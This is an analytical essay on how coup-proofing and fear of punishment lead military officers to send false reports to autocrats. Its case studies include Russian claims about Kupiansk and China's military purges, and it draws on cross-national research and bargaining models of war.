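Some of the early evidence that Putin's subordinates were misleading him came from his opponents. In late March 2022, about five weeks after the invasion began, the White House stated that Putin's advisers were misinforming him about his military's poor performance because they were too scared to tell him the truth. Madhani and Merchant (2022) reported in *Putin's 'yes men' advisers are lying to him about the invasion* that this was a finding of US intelligence. European officials took a similar view, according to Reuters' *Putin misled by 'yes men' in military*. The National Interest's *Are Putin's Advisers Lying to Him About the War in Ukraine?* quotes an anonymous American official who claimed that Putin had not known his army was using and losing conscripts.

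The American government had a reason to publish this whether or not it was fully accurate. The Hill's *US says Putin feels ‘misled’ by Russian military* points out that the Biden administration was releasing intelligence about Russia to disrupt Moscow's plans. A public claim that Putin's generals were deceiving him could have served that purpose by making him trust them less. The government also claimed that Putin felt misled by the military and that this had caused persistent tension. If so, he had learned at least part of the truth by then.

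The statement covered the first weeks of the fighting, so it does not explain why Putin invaded. It also does not show whether the FSB, Russia's main domestic security service, misjudged Ukraine beforehand or knowingly told Putin what he wanted to hear. Secrecy could also have led Putin to misjudge Ukraine, without anyone lying to him, if he kept his plans within a small circle as Saddam did before invading Kuwait. The evidence about what he has heard since late 2025 is much better.

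### The reports from Kupiansk

On 20 November 2025, Putin visited a command post and heard that Russia controlled Kupiansk, a rail hub in northeastern Ukraine, a claim that Ukraine's general staff immediately denied (Oliynyk, 2025, *Putin told Kupiansk is allegedly under Russian control*). Putin asked Colonel-General Sergei Kuzovlev whether his troops had finished everything, and Kuzovlev said yes. Putin awarded him the Gold Star, Russia's highest military honor. Euromaidan Press' *Putin clings to phantom victories as generals feed him battlefield fiction* recounts the exchange in a summary of a Financial Times investigation.

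Three weeks later, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine recorded a video at Kupiansk. A Ukrainian commander said that no more than 200 Russian soldiers remained in the city and that Ukrainian troops had cut them off, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Zelensky records message from Kupyansk amid reports of Ukrainian counterattack* (2025). Asked about the video during his annual live broadcast on 19 December, Putin first said that he did not follow such things, then called Zelenskyy a talented actor (Pohorilov, 2025, *Putin responds to Zelenskyy's video near Kupiansk sign*).

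Russia's later claims contradict each other. In May 2026 the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, described advances west of Kupiansk, which would put Russian troops beyond a city they had not taken. In late June Putin said that his forces were closing in on it (Zakharchenko 2026, *Putin Claims Russian Forces Are Closing In on Kupyansk*). On 16 October, in a briefing for television cameras, Gerasimov told Putin that Russia had captured the city. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group that tracks the front, found that small Russian assault groups had entered Kupiansk but that Russia did not control it (cited in Quinn 2026, *Putin Brutally Mocked by His Own for Bogus War Briefing*). The generals' claim of November 2025 was therefore still false nearly a year later.

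At the October briefing, Putin also said that Russia had seized 6,500 square kilometers since the start of the year. Other estimates vary widely, but all are lower. According to Quinn, Putin's figure was about 45 percent higher than what independent monitors had documented and five times the gain shown by DeepState, an online map of the front. The Institute for the Study of War estimated that Russia gained only 119 square kilometers from January to October, after subtracting the ground that Ukraine had retaken.

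### Why Russian officers exaggerate

Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, thinks the problem starts with Putin's objectives. Kirichenko (2026), in *Does Putin Have Any Clue About the Real Ukrainian Frontline?*, quotes Lee as saying that commanders at all levels receive unrealistic goals and deadlines, and lie to avoid being relieved of command. One Russian blogger's account from the Kupiansk area fits this explanation. The army reportedly replaced a regiment's commander for making too little progress toward two villages, then gave his successor until 1 January 2026 to take both.

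Russian officers can also gain by exaggerating. Russian military bloggers, most of whom support the war, call these false dispatches "pretty reports." According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kremlin uses fabricated battlefield reports to push maximalist demands in Ukraine talks* (2026), a prominent blogger complained in November 2026 that officers describe a limited raid as the capture of a whole town to win promotion, and that the claims grow as they move up the chain of command. Small exaggerations could add up to a large error. If a unit advances 5 kilometers and each of four levels of command adds 20 percent, the report that reaches Moscow describes an advance of more than 10 kilometers. Lee says that Russian commanders have maps showing their troops 10 to 15 kilometers farther forward than they are.

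Some false reports may have been true when an officer first sent them. Pressorg24's *российские генералы начали показывать Путину фейковые победы в Украине*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report from November 2026, quotes a source who said that by the time everyone has reported a success, the troops have already retreated. Headquarters then orders an advance from positions that Ukraine still holds. Lee says that commanders also send soldiers forward to raise a flag for a photograph, and that Ukraine has inflicted heavy losses on the units that do this.

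Some units now fabricate the photographic evidence as well. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, documents Russian sources using AI-generated videos to claim places Russia had not seized. The Institute found at least 35 possible cases from June to August 2026 and had high confidence that ten were fakes. The Financial Times's sources thought such videos probably reach Putin. Fake videos make distorted reporting harder to correct, because a headquarters that distrusts written reports would naturally ask for video.

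Lying can still be risky for a Russian officer. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026), citing the Institute for the Study of War's assessment of 5 December, reports that the military dismissed a commander who had presented manipulated videos of advances that never happened. But a general received a medal for a false report about a city, so the risk of punishment may be too low to change much.

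### Whether Putin believes the reports

Putin may know that many of these claims are false. Dickinson (2025), in *'Putin is lying'*, argues that Putin boasts to strengthen Russian support for the war, discourage Ukrainians and, above all, persuade President Trump to support a peace on the Kremlin's terms. Russia has used the claims this way. At peace talks in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, its negotiators claimed that Russia had captured half of the territory Ukraine held in the Donbas, and Zelenskyy responded with video evidence that Ukraine still controlled it.

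The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 22, 2025* (2025) concludes that false reports are nonetheless likely shaping Putin's understanding of the battlefield. It cites two officials who told the Financial Times that the military and security authorities regularly exaggerate Ukrainian casualties to him and play down Russian failures. It also notes that Defense Minister Andrei Belousov exaggerated Russia's gains in a speech on 17 December, Gerasimov exaggerated them further in his on the 18th, and Putin went further still in his on the 19th. The institute suggests that officials may be competing to bring Putin good news, and that his own exaggeration probably encourages them.

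If this is right, Putin can be both deceived and lying. Suppose Russia has taken 10 villages, his generals report 20, and he announces 30. He knows he is exaggerating, but he thinks he is overstating the true number by half when he is tripling it. His statement in June that Russian troops were closing in on Kupiansk suggests that he had learned by then that they did not hold it, though it could also mean that nobody had kept the story consistent. The Institute for the Study of War's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 16, 2026* (2026) similarly left open whether the generals are unaware of the realities of the battlefield or unwilling to admit them.

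Putin has long assumed that Russia can outlast Ukraine and its Western supporters, so the reports may simply confirm what he already thinks. Like Stalin, he has access to better information, since Ukraine publishes videos from the cities he claims to hold and even friendly bloggers ridicule the briefings. Ukraine's secrecy has probably added to the confusion. Verbalaitis (2026), in *Putin's Battlefield Boasts Collapse in Humiliating Fashion*, attributes some of the Kremlin's errors to Ukrainian self-censorship about the fighting. Those errors would then result from Ukrainian deception rather than from a lack of candor among Russians.

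The most useful comparison is within Putin's own government. The December assessment found that economic officials, such as central bank head Elvira Nabiullina, were more willing to report bad news than the generals. Both groups serve Putin, so fear of him alone cannot explain why the generals lie. One possible reason is that economic officials command no troops, so Putin can tolerate independent people in those jobs. But the difference may have nothing to do with coups, because budget figures are also much harder to falsify than the position of a front line.

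The Wagner mercenary group's mutiny in June 2023 gave Putin reason to worry about armed men at home. But officers are known to have sent false reports to keep their posts, win promotion and meet impossible deadlines, and a ruler with no fear of a coup could create the same pressures. Russia is therefore strong evidence that authoritarian armies can send false reports upward for years, but much weaker evidence that coup-proofing is the cause.

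### China's purges since 2023

China has not fought a comparable war that would reveal what its officers are hiding, and it has replaced officers on a much larger scale. Dozens of senior officers have faced investigation or prosecution since early 2023, according to MP-IDSA's *Xi Jinping, the Chinese Military and the Struggle for Power* (2026). *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that China has probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022.

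The most important removals came in 2026. On 24 January the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, as OPB's *China’s top general under investigation in latest military purge* (2026) reported. Zhang was the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and which commands the armed forces, and Liu was the chief of its Joint Staff Department. On 28 August the standing committee of China's legislature announced their removal from the state version of the commission. On 21 September the Communist Party expelled them from the party and from military service for what Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) called "serious discipline and law violations."

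*China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) reports that only two of the commission's seven seats were filled in early November, by Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who oversees military discipline. The party had promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, its top governing body, on 29 October. *China’s Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026), citing a New York Times report, describes him as a former political commissar who has led the purges.

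These removals will probably make officers less candid. RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, predicts mistrust and anxiety across the party and state. Zhang Youxia and Liu were also among the few serving generals with combat experience. Zhang fought in China's war with Vietnam in 1979, and Liu in border clashes with Vietnam in the 1980s. Talmadge found that rulers who fear coups often remove officers who have proved themselves in battle. The removal of Zhang and Liu fits that pattern, although they may have lost their posts for other reasons. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that key posts remain vacant, so Xi may have no experienced officer left to advise him on some subjects.

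But the purges could also improve Xi's information. Corruption and false reports tend to go together. An officer who has stolen the money for fuel has to report that the depots are full, and an officer who has bought his post does not want a realistic exercise that would expose him. Investigators who remove such people and check the depots may give the ruler his first accurate count. Xi seems to intend something like this. OPB reports that analysts believe he wants both to reform the military and to ensure its loyalty. Wu (2026), in *China elevates a military general to the Politburo*, reports that the wider campaign now also covers officials who perform badly. However, it is an inference that punishing corruption has made Chinese readiness reports more accurate.

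The two effects could also cancel out. Suppose that 40 of 100 brigades are unfit to fight. Before a purge, half of the commanders of those 40 are corrupt and report that their brigades are ready, so the ruler hears of only 20 problems. The purge replaces every corrupt commander with one who is not corrupt, but it also frightens the commanders, and half of those with unfit brigades now hide the problem. The ruler still hears of only 20, and he may be worse off because he now believes that he has removed the commanders who lied to him.

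The purge should make candor safer if investigators punish false readiness reports but protect officers who admit a shortage, and riskier if they treat pessimistic reports as a sign of disloyalty or poor performance. Their approach is especially important because Zhang Shengmin, who heads the search for disloyal and corrupt officers, is also the only officer left on the commission to tell Xi how ready the army is, and no other member can contradict him. An officer might reasonably hesitate to bring bad news to someone who could have him investigated, although nothing public shows how Zhang treats such officers.

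It is uncertain whether Xi fears a coup. RSIS reads the official language about Zhang Youxia and Liu as accusing them of faction-building, which would be consistent with Xi fearing that they were gathering a personal following. But his anti-corruption campaign has punished more than 200,000 officials since 2012, and most of them could never have threatened him with force. King's College London's *Why Xi purged China's top military general* (2026) traces his habit of removing senior figures back to the early 2010s, when the targets included civilian politicians such as Bo Xilai. If Sudduth is right that rulers purge officers who are too weak to resist, the scale of the removals is also poor evidence that Xi is in immediate danger.

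For now, Xi has to judge his army mainly by exercises and inspections. Iraq's Golden Falcon exercise suggests that these may reveal little. It would be a more encouraging sign if a Chinese commander kept his post after reporting that his unit had failed an exercise.

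## Cross-country evidence and rival explanations

A few famous cases cannot show whether coup-proofing usually harms an army or its reports, partly because historians pay most attention to armies that failed. Researchers have therefore compared larger numbers of wars and crises. Most of these comparisons link coup-proofing to poor performance in war. They provide much less evidence about whether rulers receive accurate reports, because most of the studies measure casualties, victories and defeats, and an army can lose for many reasons unrelated to what its ruler knew.

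### Losses and defeats

In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) tested whether the more heavily coup-proofed side in a war does worse on the battlefield. They argue that coup-proofing weakens soldiers' leadership and initiative and makes it harder to coordinate different units. They measure each side's coup-proofing relative to its opponent's, so a coup-proofed army should struggle against an opponent that doesn't fear coups but have no advantage or disadvantage against one that is equally coup-proofed. Powell cites their work as evidence that counterbalancing makes a state less effective in combat.

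States fought few wars with each other in those years, so the result rests on a fairly small number of conflicts. Its connection to information is also indirect. Coordination depends partly on commanders telling each other the truth, but an army with poor leadership and little initiative would lose battles even if every report were accurate.

Earlier studies often used the cruder measure of whether a country had recently had a coup. Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, point out that this measure treats the United States and Iraq as equivalent in their 1991 war, since neither had recently had one. The United States had no coups because its officers accepted civilian rule, while Iraq had none because Saddam Hussein purged anyone who might attempt one.

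Narang and Talmadge built a dataset from thirteen questions about each country's army at the time of a war. Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* reports that the dataset covers the countries that fought interstate wars over the last century. The questions include whether an intelligence agency watches the regular army, whether the army has recently put down dissent, and whether the top leader is a former officer. They found that states are substantially less likely to win if they coup-proof or if their armies have a large role at home, even after accounting for regime type and material strength.

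The largest effects concern personnel and domestic duties. According to Chicago Policy Review, armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose, and armies heavily involved in domestic administration lost at nearly three times the rate of others. It also reports that every army that excluded officers in this way lost in under six months. That is hard to reconcile with the case of Iraq, which favored loyal officers and fought Iran for nearly eight years without being defeated, so the finding probably applies to a narrower group of wars than it seems to.

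Narang and Talmadge found no significant effect from paramilitary forces, which is some evidence against the view that rival forces cause much of the harm from coup-proofing. One possible reason is that many secure governments also keep militarized police, so the presence of such a force is a poor sign of coup-proofing. Another possible reason is that bad officers harm an army more than rival forces do. *Capital gains* (2026) suggests that national averages may hide some of the effect. It argues that counterbalancing changes how troops' effectiveness varies with their distance from the capital.

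One of the thirteen questions does concern information, namely whether civilian leaders and officers regularly exchange it in an established forum. But a forum is useful only if people can speak honestly there. Saddam met his generals often, and many of them used the meetings to flatter him.

### Pairs of similar armies

Talmadge's own comparisons cover far fewer countries in much more detail. North and South Vietnam had common cultural roots, poor rural economies, authoritarian governments and a history of French rule, so these features are unlikely to explain any differences in how their armies worked. Her book *The Dictator's Army* adds a second pair, Iraq and Iran, and describes each army's organization separately from how it fought.

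In *Roundtable XII-11* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2021), political scientists discuss why some armies fight better than others. According to the roundtable, Talmadge counts an army as effective if it can carry out basic tactics and complex operations, whether or not it wins. This is a sensible standard, since a skilled army can lose to a much larger one.

Talmadge has to identify which rulers fear a coup. Nobody can observe this fear directly, and inferring it from coup-proofing would be circular, because the fear is supposed to explain the coup-proofing. Talmadge therefore uses two indicators, the strength of a regime's political institutions and its past relations with the army. South Vietnam scored badly on both. In 1954 the army's chief of staff boasted that he could start a coup with a telephone call. Officers attempted one in 1960, two pilots bombed the presidential palace in 1962,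 and a coup succeeded in 1963. North Vietnam had no coups or attempts, and many of its leaders held senior posts in both the party and the army.

The comparison includes some direct evidence about reporting. North Vietnamese units held "self-criticism sessions" to discuss their recent performance, and the government collected the lessons and passed them on. Commanders of the war in the South attended a yearly Politburo meeting in Hanoi. Talmadge finds that officers gained nothing by hiding problems and were not punished for reporting bad news. Some of this evidence comes from the army's official history and party documents, which may describe how officers were supposed to behave rather than how they behaved.

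South Vietnam's 1st Division is a useful check because it served the same government as the other divisions. It was close to the North and too far from Saigon to do much to help or stop a coup. President Thieu gave it to Ngo Quang Truong, a skilled tactician with no interest in politics, who chose battalion commanders for their ability and held regular, realistic exercises. However, Truong had just helped crush a protest movement in the area, so Thieu had reason to trust him wherever he served. The evidence about the division also concerns promotion and training, and it does not show that Truong's reports to Saigon were more accurate than other generals'.

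Talmadge's work is difficult to use as evidence about information because she treats promotion, training, command and information as four parts of one package. A battalion that never trains will probably fight badly even if its commander reports every shortage. South Vietnam's government mishandled all four parts, so comparing it with the North cannot show how much of its army's poor performance came from bad information.

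### Advice before a crisis

Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) comes closer to measuring what leaders know. Jost asks why states start conflicts they lose, and why their leaders misjudge the chances of victory. He argues that the institutions that give a leader the best information also give officials the power to punish the leader. Many leaders therefore choose worse advice in exchange for political safety. He tests this with a cross-national dataset and detailed histories of China, India, Pakistan and the United States.

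*Decision-Making During International Crisis* examines six American crises, including the Berlin Blockade and the Korean War, in terms of how well institutions could search for information and whether agencies shared what they found. It distinguishes integrated institutions from fragmented and siloed ones. In a siloed system, agencies keep information from each other, much as Saddam's 1996 directive required his security services to do. The government judged some of the six crises correctly, so these can be compared with the ones it misjudged.

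Jost's argument extends beyond coup-proofing. American presidents do not expect their generals to overthrow them, but they may still keep officials out of decisions for fear of leaks or public opposition. If Jost is right, fear of a coup is one of several reasons a leader might give up good advice. This supports the idea of a trade-off between safety and information, but it also means the trade-off would remain if coups became impossible.

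Losing a war is an imperfect sign that a leader misjudged the odds, since a leader who correctly sees a 70 percent chance of victory will still lose three times in ten. Dan Reiter, who chaired the roundtable, also argues that a well-informed autocrat might start a war at poor odds, because autocrats can use repression to stay in power after a defeat and so have less to fear from one than elected leaders do. He thinks elected leaders are also better informed, because they benefit from open debate and less politicized armies.

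Rulers can start a losing war because they are misinformed about the odds or because they know the odds and gamble anyway. These explanations are easiest to tell apart with evidence of what the ruler expected. Jost includes accountability as a rival explanation in his statistical analysis, which is a useful precaution, although unaccountable leaders may also be the ones who get the worst advice.

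### Culture, poverty and fear of punishment

Armies may fight and report badly for reasons unrelated to coups. Kenneth Pollack's *Armies of Sand* (2019) emphasizes culture and economic development in explaining the performance of Arab armies. Officers from a society that discourages people from contradicting their superiors could plausibly hide bad news, even from a ruler who trusts them. A poor country's army may also have too few trained clerks and mechanics to track how many of its vehicles work.

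Neither culture nor poverty explains the differences between the two Vietnams or the rapid improvement of Iraq's army. South Vietnam had the money and facilities for training, and its American allies treated training as a top priority, but most of its units still trained very little. Culture and development could still affect how much harm coup-proofing does. A ruler who promotes officers for loyalty will probably find better ones in a country with many educated people.

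*Rulers and Generals* offers another explanation. It argues that autocrats cannot reliably promise to treat a dismissed general humanely, so their generals are less willing to use their expertise in battle. The ruler in this model knows little about local conditions or the general's ability, and has to judge him by results. The general may therefore prefer an ordinary plan, even if it fails, to a clever one that he would have to defend. This would hurt an army even if its ruler did not fear a coup, though a ruler who does may be especially reluctant to let a famous general retire in peace.

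### Ethnic inequality

In the most thoroughly tested rival explanation, Jason Lyall's *Divided Armies* (2020) argues that soldiers fight badly for a state that has mistreated their ethnic group. His dataset covers 250 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, including civil wars and colonial wars that earlier datasets left out. A second team of students checked the coding for errors.

Lyall gives each army an inequality score from 0 to 1, based on each group's share of the soldiers and how the state treated that group before the war. For example, suppose 50 percent of the soldiers come from a favored group, 30 percent from a group that faces discrimination and 20 percent from a group that the state has violently repressed. If these kinds of treatment count as 0, 0.5 and 1, the army scores 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35.

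Lyall then compares these inequality scores with four signs of poor performance: losing more soldiers than the enemy, mass desertion, mass defection, and using troops to stop their own side from running away. All four become more likely as inequality rises. He finds only a weak correlation between inequality and regime type, so inequality is not simply a proxy for dictatorship.

Part of Lyall's explanation is that soldiers from different groups trust each other less in unequal armies, so they share less information and react more slowly. Such an army could look much like one that a ruler has divided for fear of a coup, although in Lyall's account the problem starts with ordinary soldiers rather than the ruler's generals.

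Inequality leaves many defeats unexplained. Alexander Downes, another member of the roundtable, notes that among the most equal quarter of armies, 119 lost more soldiers than they killed. Egypt lost to Israel in 1967 although both armies had low inequality scores and Egypt's (0.05) was lower than Israel's (0.145). Downes attributes Egypt's defeat to the struggle between President Nasser and Field Marshal Amer. Drawing on work by the political scientist Risa Brooks, he argues that the two men shared power but disagreed about how aggressively to confront Israel, so they stopped sharing information, and Nasser overestimated his army. On this account, poor information explains the defeat better than inequality does, but the poor information resulted from a divided leadership, which coup-proofing may or may not have caused.

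Lyall replies that when two armies have nearly equal scores, other factors such as technology or luck can decide the result. He also suggests looking for divisions that his score misses, such as class or ideology. The first reply is reasonable, but the second makes the theory harder to test, since a researcher who looks hard enough can probably find some division in any defeated army.

Differences between opponents can also distort a comparison. The Mahdist state in Sudan, one of Lyall's examples, had an army with an inequality score of 0.01 in its first war and about 0.68 in its second, when it performed much worse. Kristen Harkness objects that the army fought mainly Egyptian troops in the first war but faced a determined British invasion in the second. Even the first army lost heavily when it met British units. Lyall answers that it did not suffer mass desertion or defection in those battles,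 which suggests that inequality affected cohesion even if British strength explains many of the casualties.

Ethnic inequality and coup-proofing are hard to separate because one can cause the other. A ruler who gives the best commands to his own group, as Hafez al-Asad did in Syria, protects himself from a coup and also makes the army less equal. Downes suspects that leaders often exclude groups because they see those groups as threats. Lyall replies that exclusion often creates the threat. If both are right, estimates of the harm from inequality will include some of the harm from coup-proofing, and vice versa, when a study measures only one of them.

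These explanations mostly concern fighting, but each also has implications for reports:

| Explanation | Where reports should be worst | What should improve them |
|---|---|---|
| Coup-proofing | Units best placed to join a coup | A foreign threat that frightens the ruler more than his officers do |
| Culture | Throughout the army, even under a secure ruler | Slow social change |
| Lack of resources | The poorest units, with errors in both directions | Money, schooling and equipment |
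| Ethnic inequality | Units with many soldiers from mistreated groups | Better treatment of those groups |
| Fear of punishment | Commanders who expect prison or death after a failure | A credible promise of safe retirement |

Iraq's improvement after 1986 fits the coup-proofing row best. The false reports from Russian officers in Ukraine fit the last row at least as well as the coup-proofing row, because many of the officers seem to fear dismissal for missing a deadline.

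### Control without a weaker army

Reiter argues that some governments have secured political control of their armies without making them less effective. If so, researchers should ask which kinds of control weaken an army, instead of treating all coup-proofing as the same.

North Vietnam is a plausible example. Its security police watched officers as well as civilians, and even small units had political officers. But by the later 1960s the political officers mainly handled indoctrination and morale, and avoided interfering in combat decisions. Party membership helped a soldier's career, but Talmadge reports that the long debate over political reliability and military skill ended in favor of skill. China's army, also under a single ruling party, fought well in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962.

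It is unclear whether these regimes solved the ruler's problem or never faced it. North Vietnam's leaders had little reason to fear a coup, so their methods might not protect a ruler whose officers want to remove him.

If De Bruin is right about presidential guards, such a ruler could instead keep a strong guard and let his generals talk to each other. Talmadge doubts that this would satisfy a frightened ruler, because even a good guard might lose to an effective army. She notes that the Soviet Union and Iran both had large parallel forces and still took other precautions.

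The guard may be a capable force. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, points out that coup-proofed states often have well-armed and well-trained units even when they neglect the rest of the army. He studied authoritarian regimes around the world from 1971 to 2011 and found that heavily coup-proofed regimes were considerably more likely to have a civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but no more likely when it was low. His explanation is that a ruler who expects a coup hesitates to send his best units away. An army can therefore look weak in a war because the ruler is holding back his best units, as Asad held back his newest tanks in 1973.

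### Why the comparisons can mislead

Rulers' decisions to coup-proof depend on their circumstances, which can also affect whether they win wars. Suppose that governments with weak institutions lose 60 percent of their wars and others lose 30 percent, whether or not they coup-proof. Out of 100 governments of each kind, 80 of the weak ones coup-proof and 20 of the others do. The coup-proofed governments will then lose 54 percent of their wars, compared with 36 percent for the rest, even though coup-proofing has done no harm. Researchers can compare governments with similar institutions, but only if they can measure the relevant weaknesses.

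The opposite bias is also possible. Sudduth's *Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival* proposes that leaders become less likely to start coup-proofing as the risk of a coup rises, much as they delay purges while their officers are strong. A researcher who uses coup-proofing to measure fear could then mistake a ruler at high risk of a coup for a secure one.

Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, find that the risk of a coup declines during prolonged wars between states, because such wars close off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups. This complicates the evidence from Iraq, since Saddam may have loosened his controls not only because he feared Iran more but also because his officers had become less dangerous to him.

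Researchers also see only the wars that governments fight. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016) argue in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* that leaders who have weakened their armies compensate by seeking alliances and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If these measures deter enemies, some of the weakest armies never fight, and the wars that do occur will understate the damage from coup-proofing. A badly organized army may even be on the winning side if a powerful ally joins the war.

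Coup-proofing is also hard to measure. It can't be observed directly, so *Coup-Proofing: Latent Concept and Measurement* (2023) combines several visible indicators into a single estimate for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005. This should be more reliable than any one indicator. But a ruler who divides his forces and a ruler who terrifies his generals could receive the same score, even though only the second has given officers much reason to lie. Coders who already know that an army lost may also look harder for signs of political interference.

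Surviving records probably make misinformed rulers look more common than they are. Outsiders could read Saddam's papers because he lost a war and his government fell. Suppose that 10 of 40 coup-proofed rulers are badly misinformed. Six of those 10 lose power in a way that opens their archives, but only 3 of the other 30 do. Historians would then have papers from nine rulers, six of them badly misinformed, and could easily conclude that two-thirds of coup-proofed rulers are badly misinformed, when the true figure is a quarter.

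### Measuring the reports themselves

A better study would test the accuracy of officers' reports by comparing many of them with independent counts from the same time, such as counts of working tanks, trained crews or soldiers present. South Vietnam is a promising case because American advisers kept their own figures on its units. A researcher could subtract the advisers' figure from the commander's and see whether the gap was larger in units that the government watched more closely.

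The study should also follow units over time to separate coup-proofing from other causes. A coup in a neighboring country, for example, might frighten a ruler into tightening control of the units near his capital without directly changing the condition of their tanks. Before the change, these units might report 85 percent of their tanks as working when inspectors find 80 percent; afterward, they might report 88 percent when inspectors find 70. The exaggeration would have grown from 5 points to 18. If it grew from 5 to 8 points in distant units that the ruler left alone, the tighter controls would account for about 10 points of the 13-point increase, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

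In this example the army has also weakened, with the share of working tanks near the capital falling from 80 to 70 percent. A study of battlefield losses would not separate that decline from the growing exaggeration. Measuring the two separately would show whether coup-proofing mostly damages the army or the ruler's knowledge of it.

The inspectors would have to be independent of the ruler, or they might exaggerate for the same reasons as the officers. The sample should include armies that won, armies that never fought and rulers who did not fear a coup. Records of the orders the ruler gave after reading the reports would also help, since they may show whether he believed them.

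## When bad reports lead to war

A ruler can badly overrate his army and stay at peace. The enemy may give in to his threats, or the ruler may distrust his officers too much to act. False reports cause a war only if they change what the ruler or the enemy decides, so their effect depends on what would otherwise have kept the two sides from fighting.

### Why states usually have a reason to settle

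If two governments knew how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome and avoid the losses of fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows that there can still be agreements both prefer to war when nobody knows who will win. Suppose two states have to divide $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of taking everything. Each expects 0.5 × 100 - 20 = $30 from war, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30.

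More generally, suppose state A would beat state B with probability *p*, and war would inflict losses of *a* on A and *b* on B, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. Both states prefer peace if a settlement gives A a share between *p* - *a* and *p* + *b*. Political scientists call this the bargaining range. It always exists if states can divide what they want and their leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake.

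Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might fail to agree. One is a commitment problem, in which at least one side would later have reason to break the deal. The other is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that its enemy does not, and it may gain by hiding them or lying about them.

Fearon's example of the second problem is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. The two estimates therefore added up to well over 100 percent. The Japanese knew how much recent reforms had improved their army, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe it if Japan had told them.

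### A ruler who does not know his own army

This standard account assumes that a government knows its own strength and hides it from the enemy, but a ruler whose officers deceive him lacks that knowledge. Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker, so his model leaves out officers who hide things from their ruler. He mentions yes-men only in a footnote, as one of the irrational causes of overconfidence suggested by the historian Geoffrey Blainey. But choosing yes-men can be rational, because a ruler who expects abler officers to overthrow him may reasonably accept less accurate reports in exchange for safety.

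This kind of ignorance is harder to correct through diplomacy. Two well-informed governments that could check each other's claims would reach similar conclusions about who would win. A deceived ruler could show the enemy all his files, but they would contain the same false reports that his tanks worked. The enemy may even understand his army better than he does. Japanese intelligence in 1904 clearly understood Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia. But the ruler has little reason to believe an enemy who calls his army weak, because the enemy has good reason to say so whether or not it is true.

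Overconfidence does not always lead to war. In the example of the $100, suppose officers convince a ruler that he has an 80 percent chance of winning when the true figure is 50. He now demands at least $60. An enemy who knows the true odds would rather give him up to $70 than fight, so both would accept any deal that gives him between $60 and $70. A deal becomes impossible only if the ruler puts his chances above 90 percent. His mistake could even get him a better deal, if the enemy realizes that he believes his own claims.

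The enemy may not realize this. If it knows that the ruler's army is in poor condition, it may assume that he knows too and is bluffing. Governments often dismiss threats as bluffs. In July 1914, the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" before Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia.

Suppose the enemy thinks the ruler is equally likely to be well informed, in which case he would accept $30, or deceived, in which case he would fight if offered less than $60. (These numbers extend Fearon's example but are not his.) If the enemy offers $60, it is sure of peace and keeps $40. If it offers $30, it keeps $70 when the ruler accepts and expects $30 from war when he refuses, for an average of $50. The enemy therefore does better with the lower offer, despite the 50 percent risk of war. It would make the higher offer only if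 it thought the ruler was more than 75 percent likely to be deceived.

The same offer can therefore lead to either peace or war. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, historians can show that a ruler was deceived and that this made war more likely, but will find it much harder to show that the war would not have happened without the deception.

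States sometimes try to prove their strength by doing something expensive, such as mobilizing troops. Fearon explains that this is informative only if a weaker or less determined state might be unwilling to do it. A deceived ruler will mobilize a weak army because he thinks it is strong. The enemy can correctly conclude that he is confident, but may then wrongly assume that his army is strong. It might make concessions even though his army could not have fought.

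### When a report of readiness should change a decision

Bad information can also make a ruler too cautious. Suppose a ruler is deciding whether to attack a neighbor, and there is a 60 percent chance that his army is ready (the numbers are invented). An attack is worth +10 to him if the army is ready and -20 if it is not, while peace is worth 0. He should attack only if he thinks the chance of readiness is above two-thirds.

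Officers whose army is ready always say so. Officers whose army is unready admit it with probability *h*, which measures their candor. When the ruler hears that the army is ready, the chance that it really is ready is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × (1 - *h*)).

The table shows what happens if the ruler knows how candid his officers are and allows for it. The last two columns cover every time he asks for a report, including the times the officers admit that the army is unready.

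| Candor (*h*) | Chance of readiness after a report of "ready" | Does he attack after that report? | Attacks with an unready army per 100 occasions | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | Yes | 0 | +6 |
| 50% | 75% | Yes | 20 | +2 |
| 30% | 68% | Yes | 28 | +0.4 |
| 0% | 60% | No | 0 | 0 |

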